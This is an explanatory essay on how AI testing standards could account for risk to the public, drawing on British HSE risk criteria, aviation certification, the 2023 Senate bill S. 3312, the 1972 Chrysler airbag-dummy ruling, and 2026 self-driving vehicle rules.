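# Accounting for Risk to the Public in AI Testing Standards

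## What a testing standard is, and how older industries judge risk to the public

A testing standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written rule on how to test an AI system and, in some cases, on what result the system must reach. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies now write such rules for products as different as self-driving cars and general-purpose chatbots. Much of the debate about them concerns risk to the public, meaning the people who may be harmed if a system fails, many of whom never chose to use it. A 2023 US Senate bill included the question of whether each standard "takes into account" that risk. Answering it requires a definition of risk and a rule for how much is too much. AI policy has no settled version of either, while aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have worked with both for decades.

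### How to test, and what result is good enough

Aviation has separate rules for how to test equipment and what results to accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises makers of large aeroplanes on how to prove that their systems are safe. For test methods, the FAA refers manufacturers to DO-160, a document from the standards body RTCA that sets out conditions and procedures for testing equipment against environmental stresses such as vibration and heat. A laboratory can follow those procedures without finding out whether the aeroplane is safe enough to carry passengers. A separate regulation sets the required level of safety by saying that any failure that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable".

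US bills and agencies call the whole examination of an AI system testing, evaluation, validation and verification, or TEVV. A TEVV standard with a procedure but no pass mark produces comparable measurements, but leaves readers to decide whether the results are good enough. A standard with a pass mark but no procedure is arguably worse, since each company can pick the test its product is most likely to pass. For the pass mark to mean anything, the assessment must also be replicable, which means that another competent team can carry it out from its description and reach the same finding.

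### Hazard, exposure and two kinds of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, offers some of the clearest definitions of hazard and risk. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the agency decides which risks to allow. HSE defines a hazard as a thing's potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something in a stated way. A tank of petrol is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on who lives nearby and how well the owner maintains the tank.

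The severity of the harm matters too. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) treated risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, led by Sir Frank Layfield, who wanted guidelines that ordinary people could read and dispute. Companies often use the word "risk" differently. The international standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a firm can lower its own risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, without changing the risk to the public.

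A probability means little unless we know whom it covers. HSE gave the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of one in twenty million would be meaningless because almost no one counted in it hang-glides. Exposure means who comes into contact with a hazard, how often and for how long, and it determines the denominator of a risk figure. Industries choose different denominators. HSE mostly counts deaths per person per year, while the FAA counts failures per hour of flight.

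Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a set period. To calculate it for a nuclear plant, engineers estimate how likely each important failure is, how much radioactivity it would release, and what dose would reach a hypothetical person at a given spot, allowing for the weather and whether that person is indoors. Then they add up the results for all the failures. Societal risk is the harm a system may do across a population, including harm from rare events that affect many people at once.

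The two can part company, as a worked example shows. Suppose 100 million people use a product, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying from it in any year:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

Now take a product with just as many users that harms nobody in an ordinary year, but carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a single disaster in which 10,000 of them die:

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

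If the disaster strikes users at random, even the individual risk is identical. The disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a given user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the victims, so each user's risk is 1 in 10 million. HSE gave the same figure for death by lightning, a risk people treat as negligible, partly because lightning generally kills only one person at a time.

Only the spread of outcomes differs, but this matters a lot in practice. When deaths occur singly and independently, the yearly count will nearly always fall between 3 and 20, so a regulator with decent records can spot the problem within a year or two and act. The disaster-prone product kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. After ten years on the market, there would still be a 99% chance that it had killed nobody, and a regulator could learn almost nothing from those ten years about whether the true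 yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

HSE had a different reason for treating the cases differently, which was that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. Besides killing people, the Chernobyl accident disrupted a region, destroyed a power plant and spread fear across borders. A large accident also raises questions about responsibility and public accountability that the same number of separate deaths does not. HSE outlined a calculation that would add up the human, monetary and political harms of each possible accident, with each harm multiplied by its probability, but conceded that this would beg many questions.

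Some critics object to giving disasters extra weight. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* discusses the criticism that officials overreact to rare but striking dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking, although most early deaths do not happen in disasters. If money spent on preventing a catastrophe would save more lives on the roads, then aversion to catastrophe leads to more deaths. This is a serious objection to counting a death in a disaster as worse than an individual death. It is a weaker objection to counting the lost plant, the ruined land and the political shock, which are real harms that a death count leaves out.

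### Risks people choose and risks others impose on them

HSE estimated that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100. People accept that risk for pleasure, but no regulator would let a factory impose it on its neighbours. The climber can judge the danger, gets the enjoyment and can stop at any time. A family living below a dam has little say in whether it is built, and much of the benefit may go to people further away. HSE observed that people expect risks imposed on them to be very low compared with the ones they accept for themselves. They may also fear a danger more when they do not understand it or could not escape it.

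In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they take it voluntarily. Starr used an approach known as revealed preferences, which assumes that past accident records show which risks a society has been willing to accept, and for what benefit. After plotting risk against benefit for a range of activities, Starr concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones for the same benefit. Starr also proposed that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would make people accept about eight times the risk.

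Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. Starr had found that miners' accident rates rose with about the cube of their wages. But miners earn most of their wage for ordinary work, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour to isolate the pay for danger, and the relationship became nearly linear. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8, and for involuntary activities the power was about six after they excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit.

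Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them depends on where one measures it, and Otway and Cohen judged any single number speculative. The involuntary curve now rested on only three points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power, and many people would say that they choose to drive and to fly. The position of a point could also change greatly with the method used to estimate it. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen used another reasonable method and got about $100.

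Otway and Cohen's broader objection was to Starr's method. People made those past decisions based on the risks they perceived, often with poor information, but the records show only the actual risks. There is also little reason to expect attitudes to last from one decade to the next when technology is changing society. Otway and Cohen did accept that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important to which risks people will tolerate. Starr's finding that people accept more risk when it is voluntary is therefore better supported than his factor of 1,000. British regulators use a far smaller factor, tolerating ten times as much yearly risk for workers, who are paid and have at least some choice, as for the public.

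### Five rules for judging a risk acceptable

An acceptance criterion is a rule for judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Older industries use five main kinds: setting a numerical limit on risk, reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, comparing risk with that of what already exists, weighing benefit against risk, and following good practice.

The most famous numerical ceiling is aviation's one in a billion. The FAA asks that each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane, have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number goes back to the certification of Concorde. British officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems.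 All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total hazard by hazard proved impractical, so the officials assumed no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

So the ceiling applies to each kind of failure separately, and an aeroplane may have many. Writers on AI sometimes miss this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents one in a billion flight hours as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, a rate a thousand times lower than the one the British officials started from. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. It also generally does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems, and it does not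 accept a calculated probability below the ceiling as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The core of British safety law is a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional cases. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually require further reductions. The tolerable region lies between them. There, an activity may go ahead only if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test deliberately favours safety, and HSE expects operators to spend proportionately more as a risk approaches the upper limit.

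Papers on AI do not always give the right units for these boundary figures. The British figures below come from HSE's own documents, and the aviation figure is included for contrast.

| Level | What it measures | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | One worker's chance of death | Upper limit of tolerable risk for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Chance of death for one member of the public | Upper limit for a risk imposed "in the wider interest of society" |
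| 1 in 100,000 a year | Chance of death for one member of the public | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations |
| 1 in 1 million a year | Chance of death for one person, worker or not | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | Chance of one accident that kills 50 or more | Limit for a single major industrial activity |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Chance of one catastrophic failure condition | Ceiling for systems on large aeroplanes |

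The table's only British figure for societal risk, the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, has a political origin. It comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living around the plants, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Even so, it shows how much the results for individual and societal risk can differ. For the imaginary product with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 users, the individual risk would be broadly acceptable, at a tenth of the boundary. But the yearly chance of the accident would be five times the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more, and the death toll would be 200 times the 50 deaths at which that limit starts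 to apply.

Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Hinkley Point, suggested a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. In the 1992 revision of its nuclear document, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that anyone should tolerate from any large industrial plant. It applied Barnes's stricter limit only to new nuclear stations, reasoning that they could broadly achieve it.

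In practice, the upper limits rarely constrain operators. HSE reported a death rate in construction of 1 in 21,438 for 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers, partly because the limits were derived for the activities hardest to control. Most of the pressure on operators comes from the duty to keep reducing risk. HSE may also act when the average risk is low. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, yet HSE stepped up enforcement because negligent landlords were putting tenants at much greater risk than average.

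HSE described its figures as guidelines, and wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to instruct companies. Its use has since spread well beyond that purpose. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, links its decision-making to the document. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, says industry uses it widely too.

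A regulator can compare a new product with existing ones instead of setting an absolute level of acceptable risk. Under the guidance on aeroplane systems, a manufacturer can support its case with service experience from other aircraft if it shows that the experience is valid for the new installation. For a simple system much like those already flying, the FAA lets engineers identify and classify possible failures from the record of earlier approved designs. For a complex system, they must systematically assess the effects of each possible failure, alone and in combination with others. Comparison has limits, because a new product can match an old one that was never very safe, and years of service show little about failures that the old design could not have had.

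A benefit-risk test allows a risk if the expected benefits outweigh it. Medical devices are the standard example. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for such devices, applies this test when the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is above the manufacturer's chosen level and no practicable measure will lower it further. The device can still pass if evidence shows that the medical benefit outweighs that risk. A patient may reasonably accept an artificial heart valve that carries some danger of a fatal clot when life without the valve would probably be shorter. The reasoning is easiest to defend in cases like this, where the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit. HSE raised the broader objection that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any danger to someone.

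Judging conformity with good practice means checking whether the operator has taken the precautions that competent people in the trade already take. HSE starts here, whatever the risk estimate for the particular case. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the operator cannot omit it on the grounds that five minutes' use carries only a tiny chance of injury. Good practice can come from legislation, official codes or standards bodies such as ISO. The approach is easy to apply and compliance is easy to inspect, but it can be absurd if taken to extremes. HSE gave the hypothetical example of furniture makers having to install the clean-room technology of a medicines factory because it was the state of the art.

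When a hazard is new, there is no established good practice to follow. HSE says that regulators must then return to risk assessment and look for other measures, and consider a ban if none brings the risk down to a tolerable level. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that for AI, democratic bodies should decide what level is tolerable. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends at measuring the risk, and they object that AI companies have taken over the decision about how much to accept. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set the level through a democratically legitimate process. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that had stated its own tolerance as a probability and a severity, and they urged companies to write one down and justify any departure from the norms of other industries.

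## A 2023 US Senate bill and the car safety law behind it

In November 2023 the Republican senator John Thune and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023; S. 3312). Under the bill, the government would have written testing standards for AI systems in sensitive uses such as policing and power grids, and companies would have certified that their systems met them. The Senate's commerce committee rewrote it as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), but it never became law. Much of the bill's wording on standards matches the US law on car safety. Carmakers fought over that wording in court in 1972, and the case offers some evidence of what the bill would have meant in practice.

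### Which systems the bill covered

The U.S. Senate bill sorted AI systems by their use. Companies that deployed "high-impact" systems, which affect access to things such as housing, jobs and credit, would have had to file yearly reports. The testing standards would have applied only to "critical-impact" systems. In the 2023 text, these were systems whose decisions had a legal or similarly significant effect in one of three areas: collecting biometric data to identify people without their consent, running critical or space infrastructure, and criminal justice. The system also had to pose a "significant risk" to safety or constitutional rights. Systems solely for military or intelligence use were exempt.

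Under the 2023 text, a risk to individuals was significant only if it was severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting all at once. Read literally, this definition excludes most disasters. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people would pose a severe risk, but not a highly probable one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, objected to this in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). It pointed out that the failure of an infrastructure control system may be unlikely but catastrophic, and proposed that any one of the four features be enough.

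The committee's version largely fixed this. A risk of severe or long-lasting harm, however unlikely, would count, as would a high probability of substantial harm. But the committee didn't fix another problem the Future of Life Institute had raised, that the definition was circular. A company would have to assess its system's risk only if the system already posed a significant risk, so a company that expected no such risk could skip the assessment that might prove it wrong.

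### What the Commerce Secretary had to consider

Section 207(c) of the U.S. Senate bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue TEVV standards for critical-impact systems. The Secretary would first appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and non-profits, then draw up a three-year plan. Each draft standard would go to the committee and the public for comment. Once a standard took effect, normally six to twelve months after the Secretary issued it, companies would certify their own compliance.

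The 2023 version required each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safe, secure and transparent operation, align with existing private standards, allow for revision at least every two years, and be "stated in objective terms". Risk to the public appeared in a separate list of factors that the Secretary only had to consider. One item on that list, section 207(c)(2)(E), was whether the standard "takes into account" three matters.

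The first is "transparent, replicable, and objective assessments" of a system's risk, structure, capabilities and design. The bill defined none of these adjectives, but other parts of the text gave them some support. The requirement for objective terms was binding, and the definition of TEVV called for open and testable specifications of how a system performs in realistic use. Support for transparency was weaker, because companies did not have to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, even to the Secretary. The Future of Life Institute argued that most of the relevant information could qualify as either, and that the Secretary would have no way to notice what a company had left out.

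The bill did not specify whether "the risk posed to the public" meant individual risk, societal risk or both, and it set no unit or limit. It also did not adopt any of the five acceptance rules that older industries use. A standard that required companies to estimate how many people a failure could hurt would arguably take public risk into account, even if it let every system pass regardless of the estimate.

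The last is the diversity of methods and technologies "available to meet the objectives of the standard". This protects companies with unusual designs from a rule written around one technique. It could conflict with replicability if each company also chose its own test, because nobody could compare the results. But the wording seems to fit a less troublesome reading, in which companies may build their systems however they like but all take the same test.

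The wording weakens the clause further, because the Secretary only had to *consider whether* a standard took public risk into account. On a literal reading, the Secretary could decide that it did not and issue the standard anyway.

### Companies set their own risk tolerance

Section 206 of the U.S. Senate bill would require each company to assess its critical-impact system at least 30 days before release and then at least every two years. The company would have to describe how it decided how much risk management it needed, "based on the organization's risk tolerance". The company would therefore decide how much risk to accept, even though much of that risk would fall on other people.

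The Secretary could not block a release based on an assessment's findings. Even if the Secretary had been able to, the reporting deadline would often have made it difficult to do so in time. A company had 90 days after finishing its assessment to submit a report, so if it finished 30 days before release, the report could arrive 60 days after release.

The Future of Life Institute wanted the Secretary to be able to block systems with an unacceptable risk. The bill allowed the Secretary to ban a system if the company had broken the law intentionally, but the institute thought intent would be very hard to prove. I think this objection is right about assessments, but the bill provided another way to enforce standards. If a system failed a pass mark set in a standard, the Secretary could order the company to fix the problem, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt the violation. The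 government's power to stop a dangerous system therefore depended heavily on whether the Secretary chose to include a limit on risk in the standard.

### The same words in car safety law

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. Its rules on standards are now in section 30111 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Standards*, 2018). S. 3312 overlaps with these rules too closely for it to be a coincidence.

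| Subject | Car safety law | S. 3312 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | "practicable" | "practicable" |
| Purpose | "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" | "meet the need for safe, secure, and transparent operations" |
| Measurement | "stated in objective terms" | "stated in objective terms" |
| Fit | "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for the type of vehicle | "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for the type of AI system |
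| Public risk | Protect the public against "unreasonable risk" | Consider whether the standard takes into account "the risk posed to the public" |

The last row shows an important difference between the two texts: S. 3312 left out the word "unreasonable." The 1966 Act defined motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. The word is vague, but it requires the regulator to decide which risks are too high, a decision S. 3312 did not require.

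### Chrysler and the crash-test dummy

The leading dispute over "objective terms" concerned airbags. Around 1970, only 20 to 30% of Americans wore lap belts, and 1 to 5% wore both lap and shoulder belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, wanted protection that worked without the occupant doing anything. Its Standard 208 required such protection throughout new cars by August 1975, which in practice meant airbags.

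The standard set clear limits for passing. Manufacturers would crash cars with instrumented dummies inside, including head-on into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity), except for very brief peaks. The load on each upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a calculated score for the head had a similar limit.

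Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The court sided with NHTSA on several major questions, holding that the agency could require technology that manufacturers had not yet finished developing, that the standard was practicable, and that the agency could prefer airbags to belts. However, the court ruled against NHTSA on the test dummy.

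Judge John Peck, writing for the majority, held that an objective test has three features:

- It gives identical results when testers exactly duplicate the conditions.
- A rational procedure can settle decisively whether the product complies.
- The result comes from measuring instruments, not from people's subjective opinions.

Peck reasoned that the law made manufacturers responsible for compliance, with penalties of up to $1,000 per car, so they needed to know that a car that passed their own test would also pass the government's.

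The dummy could not give that assurance because its specification left too much open. NHTSA had adopted the specification, called J963, from SAE, the automotive engineers' professional body. A dummy's neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head. Two dummies could both meet the chest requirements and still record widely different decelerations. J963 also gave few details about how to build the head and did not set the thickness of its soft covering, which affected the readings from the instrument inside. SAE's subcommittee had warned that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

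NHTSA replied that the dummy was the best available and that better specifications would follow. It also promised not to penalise a manufacturer if a car passed the company's test but failed the agency's because of a difference between dummies. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to rely on their own judgement about what had caused the difference in results. The court held that the government could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for testing it at the same time.

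The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the court that the test procedure was too minor a part of the standard to justify throwing the whole standard out. The majority replied that the injury limits and the test procedure were the core of the standard and that the hardware was secondary. The majority had taken its definition of "objective" from the group's own earlier criticism of the dummy.

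Judge William Miller dissented in part, arguing that "objective" simply means measurable. On this view, a limit of 60 g is objective, and NHTSA could settle the details of the dummy later, as long as it did so a reasonable time before the rule took effect. Miller warned that the majority's approach would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives. He thought requiring a finished test first got the order wrong, because tests improve when a new technology creates a need for them.

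Miller was right about the delay. The court struck out the dummy specification and told NHTSA to postpone the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after it issued a better specification. A few months later, in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit confirmed that the ruling had also invalidated the injury limits. The rest of Standard 208 survived, including a rule that cars without the new protection must not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Those belts now had to pass only the older seat belt tests.

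The 1972 case is also relevant to how much a duty to "consider" something requires. The 1966 Act required the regulator to consider whether a standard was appropriate for each type of vehicle. Standard 208 included a rollover test that soft-top convertibles could not pass, and NHTSA had done little about manufacturers' complaints. The Sixth Circuit sent the issue back to the agency. A court might likewise have returned a TEVV standard to a Commerce Secretary who had ignored public risk. But the judges in the 1972 case knew from a Senate committee's report how much convertibles mattered to Congress. The committee behind S. 3312 issued no written report, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, so judges would have had much less evidence of Congress's priorities.

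### An AI test that depends on the prompts

Suppose a standard allowed an AI system that summarises evidence for prosecutors to invent a fact in no more than 1% of its summaries, and left testers to write their own prompts. One laboratory might use short, tidy case files, while another might use long, contradictory ones and ask leading questions. Both would have followed the standard, but the same system could pass in one and fail in the other. As with the dummy's neck, the test would not be objective on Peck's reading.

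The obvious repair is to fix the case files, the prompts, the version of the system, its settings and the number of attempts. Even then, many AI systems produce answers partly at random. Suppose the system invents a fact in exactly 1% of summaries on average, and each laboratory runs 500 of them. The system passes with five or fewer errors:

Chance of passing = 62%

Chance that two laboratories disagree = 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 47%

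So two careful laboratories running the same test would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. More attempts would make the verdicts more consistent for systems clearly better or worse than the limit, but a system right at the limit would still pass or fail largely by luck. A sensible standard would therefore specify how many attempts to run and how much statistical doubt to allow. This may be compatible with the 1972 ruling. The definition referred to identical results, but in its final instruction to NHTSA, the court asked only for specifications that would produce comparable ones.

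Grading is harder because someone has to decide whether a sentence invents a fact or merely draws an inference, and the ruling excluded subjective opinions. It did allow simple observations that leave no room for disagreement, such as whether a dummy's arm has left the car. A second AI system could grade consistently, but its judgements could still be wrong.

Using the same prompts in every test also has a drawback, because a developer can train its system to do well on those prompts and leave it unreliable on others. Even a perfectly repeatable test can measure the wrong thing. The court never decided whether the dummy predicted human injuries well, because it had already rejected the dummy for other reasons.

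### A standard for a water plant

A private company might use an AI system to control how much chlorine goes into a city's drinking water. Too little chlorine leaves dangerous microbes alive, and far too much could poison people. The committee's version of the U.S. Senate bill names water supply as critical infrastructure, but its testing duties apply only to non-government organisations, so it would not cover a plant that the city ran itself.

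The standard could satisfy the clause on assessments by specifying a simulated plant and a set of scenarios, such as a broken chlorine sensor, muddy river water after a storm, or false readings planted by an intruder. It would set the starting conditions and length of each run, and base the result on the chlorine level in the water leaving the plant. The clause also covers structure and design, so the company would have to document which pumps and valves the AI system controls and whether a separate device can override it.

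Under the clause on public risk, the company would have to estimate how often a dangerous dose of chlorine might get through, how long staff would take to notice, how many customers would drink the water and how badly it would hurt them. The clause probably requires only these estimates. If the standard set no limit on risk, a company could report a 1 in 50 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people and still certify the system.

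To rule this out, the Secretary would have to add a number. HSE's limit for major industrial sites, a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more, shows what such a number would involve. Suppose the company wants to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that its system is below the limit. If the simulated years are independent and none contains such an accident, the number of years it needs is *n*, where:

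(1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 15,000

Testing 15,000 years of operation might be possible in a fast simulator, but not in a real plant. The result would be only as reliable as the simulator, which may leave out the rare combination of faults that causes a disaster. The company would also need other evidence, such as proof that an independent valve shuts off the supply when the dose is wrong.

To meet the clause on diversity of methods, the standard would set the safe range for chlorine and let the company choose the design. The company could use a neural network, a conventional controller or a person who approves each change, as long as every design was tested in the same scenarios.

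The bill's definition of TEVV also included monitoring, incident tracking and ways for people to seek redress. The company would therefore have to log events such as alarms and wrong doses after the system went into use. These records would soon show whether its estimates for small, frequent faults were right, but very little about an accident expected once in 5,000 years.

### The committee's changes and the bill's fate

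The Future of Life Institute called S. 3312 the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress. Its main complaint was that companies would be "grading their own homework", and it wanted independent assessors to check compliance instead. It pointed out that nobody relies on self-certification for aeroplanes. That is a fair point, but car manufacturers do certify their own vehicles. This works tolerably well if the government can repeat the test and punish companies that fail, so objective tests are especially important under self-certification.

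The institute also wanted the bill to cover general-purpose systems more capable than GPT-4, whatever their intended use. It thought the penalties were too small. The maximum fine was $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the institute calculated that $300,000 was 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

Some of the committee's changes moved the bill closer to the institute's position. Besides widening "significant risk", the new Senate text gave the Secretary power to investigate and required the three-year plan to include a way of determining compliance. It changed the heading "Self-Certification" to "Certification", although companies would still have certified themselves. Standards no longer had to align with existing private ones, only to avoid unintentionally contradicting them. In the list of qualities that companies had to address, the committee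 replaced fairness and the management of harmful bias with constitutional rights and compliance with federal law. It did not add general-purpose systems as a category, let the Secretary block a release after reviewing an assessment, or change the clause on public risk.

The committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024. In its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) that December, the Congressional Budget Office could not determine whether complying would cost the private sector more than $200 million a year, the threshold for a major mandate, because the standards did not exist yet. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 18 December and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, without a vote by the full Senate.

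Nobody appears to have reintroduced the bill since. Senators have reintroduced two other AI bills that the committee approved on the same day, one as the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) and the other as the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office found that the 2024 versions of both placed no mandates on private companies, which may help explain why they were easier to revive.

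### The TEST AI Act's testbeds

The TEST AI Act would first have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, run a pilot programme with the Department of Energy to find out whether testbeds can help develop measurement standards for AI. The bill defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security.

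Two of those adjectives also appear in S. 3312, but they have more force in the TEST AI Act. S. 3312 directed the Secretary to consider whether a standard took replicable assessments into account, whereas under the TEST AI Act a facility must be able to run replicable tests to count as a testbed. NIST would also develop the measuring instrument before anyone had to pass a test with it, which would have suited the majority in the *Chrysler* case. Miller's worry about delay applies too, because NIST would have two years to develop the testbeds and the pilot covers only AI systems that federal agencies use.

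The bill's list of qualities that the new standards should measure includes reliability, security, privacy and bias in data, but not risk to the public. A testbed might show that a water plant's controller fails once in 10,000 runs, but someone would still have to find out how many people drink the water and decide whether that failure rate is low enough.

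## Self-driving vehicles: safety compared with human drivers

A self-driving vehicle uses software that can drive without a person watching the road. The best-known service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, which carries paying passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel. Regulators have better data on public risk for self-driving vehicles than for most other uses of AI, because operators know how many miles their cars drive, governments require them to report crashes, and their crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Even so, the rules that Britain, the United Nations and California drafted or adopted in 2026 set no maximum crash rate.

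### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle that can travel by itself "safely and legally". The Act defines safe travel only as travel to an acceptably safe standard, so it also requires the minister to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them.

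The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft would require self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the lowest standard the Act allows. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The full rules should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers.

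The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving. The draft turns this benchmark into ten principles, most of which describe behaviour. The vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should also take particular care around people such as children and cyclists, and respond safely to the emergency services.

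Officials have some experience judging whether driving is careful and competent. Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is assessing automated lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Some people had asked for a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport gave three main reasons for refusing:

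- Britain has no large self-driving fleet, so trials would produce too little data for statistically significant conclusions.
- A fair benchmark is hard to set, because some roads are more dangerous than others and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions.
- Crash figures arrive too late, after the minister has already decided whether to authorise the vehicle.

These are good reasons not to rely on crash figures before release. But the alternative assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers in tests will be as safe as careful drivers on the road. This assumption holds fairly well for people, because a learner who stops properly for pedestrians on the test route will probably recognise an unusual hazard elsewhere. Software may stop properly for pedestrians and still fail to recognise the unusual hazard.

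### UN, federal and Californian rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its regulation on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the British consultation gave a date of early 2027.

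According to Japan's representative in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the UN rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the company's system for managing safety, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Each manufacturer would explain how it defines and applies the concept, and no single approach would count as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply while comparing their cars with quite different human drivers.

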